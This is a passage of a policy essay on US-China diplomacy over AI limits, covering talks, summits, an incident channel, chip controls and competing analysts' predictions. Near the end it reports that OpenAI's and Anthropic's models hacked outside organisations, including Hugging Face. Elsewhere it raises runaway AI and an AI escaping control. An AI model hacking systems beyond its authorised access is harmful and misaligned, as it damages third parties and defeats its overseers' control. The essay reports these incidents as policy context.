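Such a freeze would do China great harm. It could mean war with the United States, and Epoch estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed to semiconductor supply shocks as the United States. Many of the chips that Chinese companies rent or smuggle also come from Taiwan. Triolo nonetheless thinks that if Beijing believed American companies were close to human-level AI, it might take action against the island that it would not otherwise have considered. An attack for this reason would come from the same fear of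 falling behind that is supposed to make China want a treaty.

Threatening Taiwan gives Beijing leverage, but that leverage is hard to use to get an agreement on AI. Washington would treat the threat as a dispute about Taiwan and would have more reason to move chip production elsewhere, which would weaken the threat over time. China can bargain more easily with its control over rare earths and other critical minerals. It restricted these exports in 2025 in retaliation for American technology controls, and it can lift such restrictions in exchange for a concession.

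## What China and the United States have offered and refused on AI

The two governments have been discussing AI since 2024, so we can check the idea that a trailing China would want limits against what Beijing has asked for. China has backed talks, conduct rules and wider access to the technology. It hasn't publicly proposed or endorsed a cap on its own compute or its models' capability. The United States hasn't publicly offered one either, so China hasn't had such an offer to refuse.

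| Step | Who proposed it | Kind of limit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva talks, May 2024 | Biden and Xi, at a 2023 meeting | none, only talks | no joint statement |
| Human control of nuclear weapons, November 2024 | American officials had urged it | conduct rule | both leaders affirmed it |
| Action plan and World AI Cooperation Organization, July 2025 | China | no cap; shared access and safety principles | organisation launched in July 2026 |
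| Beijing summit, May 2026 | China had long wanted a dialogue | none, only talks | promise of a dialogue |
| Washington summit, September 2026 | the United States proposed an incident channel | none; talks and notification | dialogue and channel |
| Shenzhen summit, November 2026 | not public | conduct rule on military AI, and undefined guardrails | both reported as agreed, without details |

### Geneva and the nuclear statement

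Most of what is known about the atmosphere in Geneva comes from the American side. Chris McGuire led policy on AI and China at Biden's National Security Council. In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, he recalls that Washington sent technical experts who described the risks both countries faced, while Beijing sent diplomats who complained about American controls on chip exports. He concludes that Beijing treats safety talks as a way to get technology.

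That may be right, but the complaints are weak evidence for it. Chinese officials consider the chip controls the biggest constraint on their country's AI, so they would probably raise them at any meeting about AI, whether or not they took its dangers seriously.

In May 2024 American officials publicly urged China to promise that humans would control any use of nuclear weapons. Biden and Xi affirmed that principle in November. Both sides gave up very little by doing so, since neither was known to want a machine to make the decision.

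McGuire calls the statement sensible but doubts that it can serve as a model, because he can't think of another military use of AI that both governments would give up. Werbach (2025), in *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0*, agrees about the difficulty, because many of the most dangerous uses of AI, such as finding unknown software flaws to attack or persuading people to become spies, are also valuable to armies and intelligence agencies.

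### An organisation for sharing AI

China made its most ambitious proposal in July 2025, when Premier Li Qiang called for a World AI Cooperation Organization. The government published an action plan for global AI governance at the same time. The plan supported safety testing and common standards but set no limits on computing power. It called for more computing infrastructure and for help to developing countries that want to build their own AI.

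*The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the organisation opened a year later with 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy. In his speech at the launch, Xi put openness first, which most people took to mean models that anyone can download. His second point was that AI must stay secure and under human control. *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (Center for American Progress, 2026) reports that some experts took this to mean China might restrict its own open models if they became a security problem. That would be a real limit on Chinese companies, but Beijing would set it alone and could lift it at any time.

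A rule against withholding technology appeals to a trailing state because the leader has more to withhold. Pakistan, a founding member of the organisation, told the UN Security Council in September 2026 that safety measures must not become "instruments of denial of technology". Roytburg reads this as a thinly veiled attack on American chip controls. The organisation also lets China present itself as the champion of poorer countries, much as China did in nuclear diplomacy.

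### Three summits

Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026 and agreed that their governments would hold a dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). They signed nothing on AI, as Stan (2026) points out in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*. CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump's Visit to China* (2026) argues that Xi's broader aim at the summit was to buy time and head off new tariffs and export controls. If so, agreeing to AI talks helped him whatever he thought of limits on AI.

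By July the two sides were planning talks for September. China's foreign ministry said it was willing to carry out what the leaders had agreed. According to Asia Times (2026), Chinese state media and commentators said that Washington wanted to talk because it feared China was gaining the upper hand. Kaiser Wilhelm II drew a similar conclusion from British interest in naval talks in 1912. If Chinese leaders believe what their commentators say, an American offer of limits could make them more confident about racing.

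Shortly before the Washington summit, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York. Bessent proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents that affect national security. His proposal became the incident channel that the two governments announced after the summit, along with a regular dialogue.

The channel is still largely undefined. According to Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026), the White House didn't explain what would count as an incident. Berkowitz notes that it's also unclear what each side would tell the other. The White House said both leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, but Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) calls it AI throughout.

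An incident channel doesn't limit what either state can build, but it could require awkward disclosures. The United States proposed the channel even though it has the more capable models and would probably have more to report at first. Washington may have thought that an unexplained attack by a runaway AI was more dangerous than an embarrassing disclosure.

Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen on 19 November to establish "minimum guardrails" for managing AI safety, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The article doesn't specify what the guardrails are. They could range from a promise to keep talking to shared tests of dangerous models, so we can't count them as a limit yet.

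The other result of that summit was an understanding that humans should take part in military decisions made with AI. Bessent described it as a ban on AI launching major military operations by itself, but neither side has explained how it would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) doesn't mention the understanding. In that account, Xi asked for closer coordination on AI safety and Trump said nothing about AI. The two leaders are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

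### Is the trailing side now the one asking?

In September, China sounded more willing than the United States to accept mutual limits on AI. Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would reject any global mechanism to control AI. Two days later, on the morning of his meeting with Xi, he wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that the Justice Department was America's guardrail. Alongside Trump at the White House, Xi said that both countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control. The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026) described Xi's remarks as showing some openness to setting boundaries and Trump's as showing none.

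Each government also described the other as agreeing with it. Trump wrote that leaving AI alone was "China's position also". According to the Chinese account of the meeting, Trump said that AI concerns the future of humanity and that the two countries should cooperate more on it. The White House had not published its own account by the next morning, according to *'Always under human control'* (Stan, 2026).

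Xi, however, asked for more dialogue, joint efforts against misuse, and human control rather than a cap, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026). He added that the two countries should draw on each other's strengths and "not guard against each other". One of his main requests that week was looser chip controls. If China got everything it asked for, it would have more chips and no new limit on how it could use them to train models.

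"Human control" is also a principle that almost any government can endorse. It would become a limit only if the two sides agreed on how to tell whether a model was under control and what to do if it wasn't. The leading state made the more specific proposal in September, the notification system.

China came closest to endorsing a capability limit in a proposal, quoted by the Center for American Progress, for "joint testing and possible regulation" of capabilities that could cause serious harm. The proposal could eventually stop a Chinese company from releasing a model. But "possible regulation" is a very weak commitment, and the proposal concerns particular dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, rather than how advanced China's AI may become.

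### Why this record fits more than one theory

A China that expects to catch up would behave much like this. It would join talks, which require little of it, and support conduct rules that do not restrict its research. It would ask for access to chips and avoid proposing a ceiling on AI until it had caught up.

A China that expected to lose might do the same. Its leaders know that Trump has rejected international controls, so they would expect him to refuse a cap. Asking for one in public would also reveal their weakness, the danger Russia's finance minister saw in 1898. They might reasonably ask for the smaller things they could get and propose a cap only in private or once Washington seemed interested.

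Another explanation is that China wants a good reputation. Talk of human control appeals to the developing countries whose support China wants, especially when the American president is calling fears about AI a hoax. If so, Beijing's position reflects the audience it wants to win over more than how it expects to do in the AI race.

China also does not seem opposed to regulating AI as such. Werbach points out that it has passed more AI laws than the United States and requires assessments of public chatbots before it licenses them. Those rules let the Communist Party control what Chinese companies do, whereas a treaty would give a rival some say over what they do. The best test of whether China would accept mutual limits would be a specific American offer, particularly one that made Beijing choose between a freeze and an equal ceiling. No such offer has been made public.

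### McGuire's case that Beijing would refuse

McGuire, writing before the Beijing summit, argues that China would see any limit on its AI capabilities as arms control and therefore distrust it. He cites Chinese military strategists who describe arms control as a struggle in which great powers protect their advantages, and who believe the Soviet Union weakened itself by making concessions to the United States. If Chinese leaders have drawn the same lesson, Gorbachev's concessions, the strongest historical example of a trailing state willing to accept limits, may be making China less willing to accept them.

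In his view, Beijing worries mainly about falling further behind the United States, not about terrorists or other groups misusing AI. By his estimate, China is about eight months behind, and it thinks it can close the gap. He therefore thinks an effective agreement is impossible as long as China believes it can catch up and doesn't fear punishment for cheating.

But McGuire also thinks China would change its mind if it saw a wide and rapidly growing gap, because it would then have good reason to accept a deal that put even modest limits on American AI. He recommends tightening export controls until the American lead is 18 or 24 months, while holding a narrow dialogue on safety. His prediction that China would refuse or accept a deal depending on its expectations is consistent with bargaining theory.

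But a wider lead also changes what the United States wants. If the leader's chance of winning in Aarne and Petrie's example rose from 80% to 90%, the trailing state would be keener to sign an equal deal, but the leader would need a concession of more than 0.2 instead of 0.08. A deal would still be possible, but it would be more lopsided. McGuire doesn't explain why an American government with such a clear lead would accept limits on itself.

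He also says that nobody could verify an agreement made under present conditions, yet he expects China to comply with a later one because superior American AI would expose cheating. He might be right, but the plan depends heavily on an ability the United States would have to develop first.

McGuire also attributes China's distrust to its lack of an experience like the Cuban Missile Crisis, which frightened American and Soviet leaders into their first serious agreements. China did have a nuclear scare in 1969, when border fighting made its leaders fear a Soviet attack, but it led to no arms control. The Cuban crisis led to a hotline and the partial test ban within a year, but it didn't persuade Moscow to accept Johnson's freeze in 1964. An AI disaster might similarly produce better communication and some shared prohibitions well before it produced a cap that kept China behind.

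### Chip controls and containment

American policy gives Chinese leaders a good reason to suspect that a limit is meant to hold them back. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen summit, the Commerce Department tightened restrictions on advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres. According to AsiaOne, Bessent said after the summit that American laboratories needed to keep their lead, and called that lead the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

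While these controls last, even an equal ceiling on training compute could work much like a freeze for China. A Chinese official could support AI safety and still consider the ceiling a bad offer.

Around the beginning of September, China's state broadcaster, CCTV, published a commentary that many observers read as Beijing's conditions for talks. The first was that the two sides distinguish real security threats from technological competition. The second was that the United States show that any rules apply equally to its own companies, for example by investigating them and submitting them to outside audits.

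Beijing may also be complaining about containment to win concessions on chips. These would help Chinese companies whether or not a safety agreement followed, so Beijing would complain even if it had no interest in limits. According to Bessent, China has ordered few of the H200 chips that Washington already allows it to buy, so it's doubtful that selling it a few more would change its view of limits. Relaxing chip controls much further might, but it would also help China catch up, which would then make a freeze less attractive to it.

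### The case for an opening

The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, is more hopeful. It argues that the two governments need a shared interest rather than trust, and that the Communist Party's wish to stay in power could provide one. An AI that escaped control and caused chaos across China would threaten the party's rule. Chinese leaders probably believe they can manage their own laboratories, so they may worry most about an American company releasing something dangerous under pressure from its investors.

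This gives a trailing state a reason to want limits besides catching up. If the leader is likely to build the most dangerous systems first, the trailing state shares the risk but has no say over the precautions. However, this is a better reason for China to want limits on American laboratories than to accept limits on its own. China would have to offer something in return, and a government that thinks its own companies are safe may see no reason to do so.

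The think tank also examined CCTV's conditions and found them easier to meet than they looked. Washington had already restricted the release of some American models, while exempting Chinese open models from its voluntary framework. A new Illinois law will require outside audits of the most advanced models from 2028. Even if China was mainly using its demands as an excuse, it could at least no longer do so once they were met.

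It recommended five results for the September talks: an urgent communication channel, a shared definition of a "genuine security threat", a working group on slowing the most advanced AI, a promise to publish research on keeping AI under control, and a joint statement by the presidents. The summit produced the channel and a further round of dialogue. Neither government announced a shared definition of a threat or an agreement to discuss slowing down.

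This was closer to what the sceptics expected. In *AI Safety*, Lewis, Rostoum and colleagues (2026) had predicted little agreement. But the result doesn't show that the Center for American Progress was wrong about Beijing, because Washington doesn't appear to have asked whether China would consider slowing down.

### What Americans say about slowing down

On 8 September Bessent said of a US pause, "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." He may be right, but he was predicting a refusal, and his prediction gave his own government a reason not to make an offer. Two weeks later Trump instead cited China's agreement as support for leaving AI alone.

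After the summit, Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". The administration seems to object more to international limits than to limits in general. According to the Center for American Progress, the administration has created what amounts to a secret licensing system for advanced American models. The administration used export controls to take two of Anthropic's models off the market for several weeks and persuaded OpenAI to restrict the release of another. So both governments are willing to restrain their own companies, but neither has offered to let the other verify those restraints.

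The leaders of some AI companies want to go further. More than 1,300 employees of leading companies signed a letter asking Washington to support international efforts to pace the automated development of AI, and OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter. Anthropic said it would welcome a lawful and verifiable way for the industry to slow down together. Both companies had briefly paused training after their models hacked outside organisations in July, but neither adopted a formal pause.

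On 23 September the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, addressed the UN Security Council. Altman asked for fast, shared reporting of incidents and said his company had slowed down before and would do so again. Amodei proposed starting with rules every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, then building ways for governments to verify each other's promises. The companies also have a commercial interest in such measures. Roytburg observes that a few rich companies can most easily afford extensive testing and verification. The head of Hugging Face, one of the organisations that OpenAI's models had hacked, told the same meeting that the greater danger was a few companies and countries controlling AI.

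Amodei's sequence makes sense for a trailing state that distrusts the leader, since China could try a rule that required little sacrifice and an inspection system before it had to consider a cap. But Anthropic also campaigns for the chip controls that Beijing regards as containment. CCTV attacked one American company, Anthropic, when it set out its conditions for talks.
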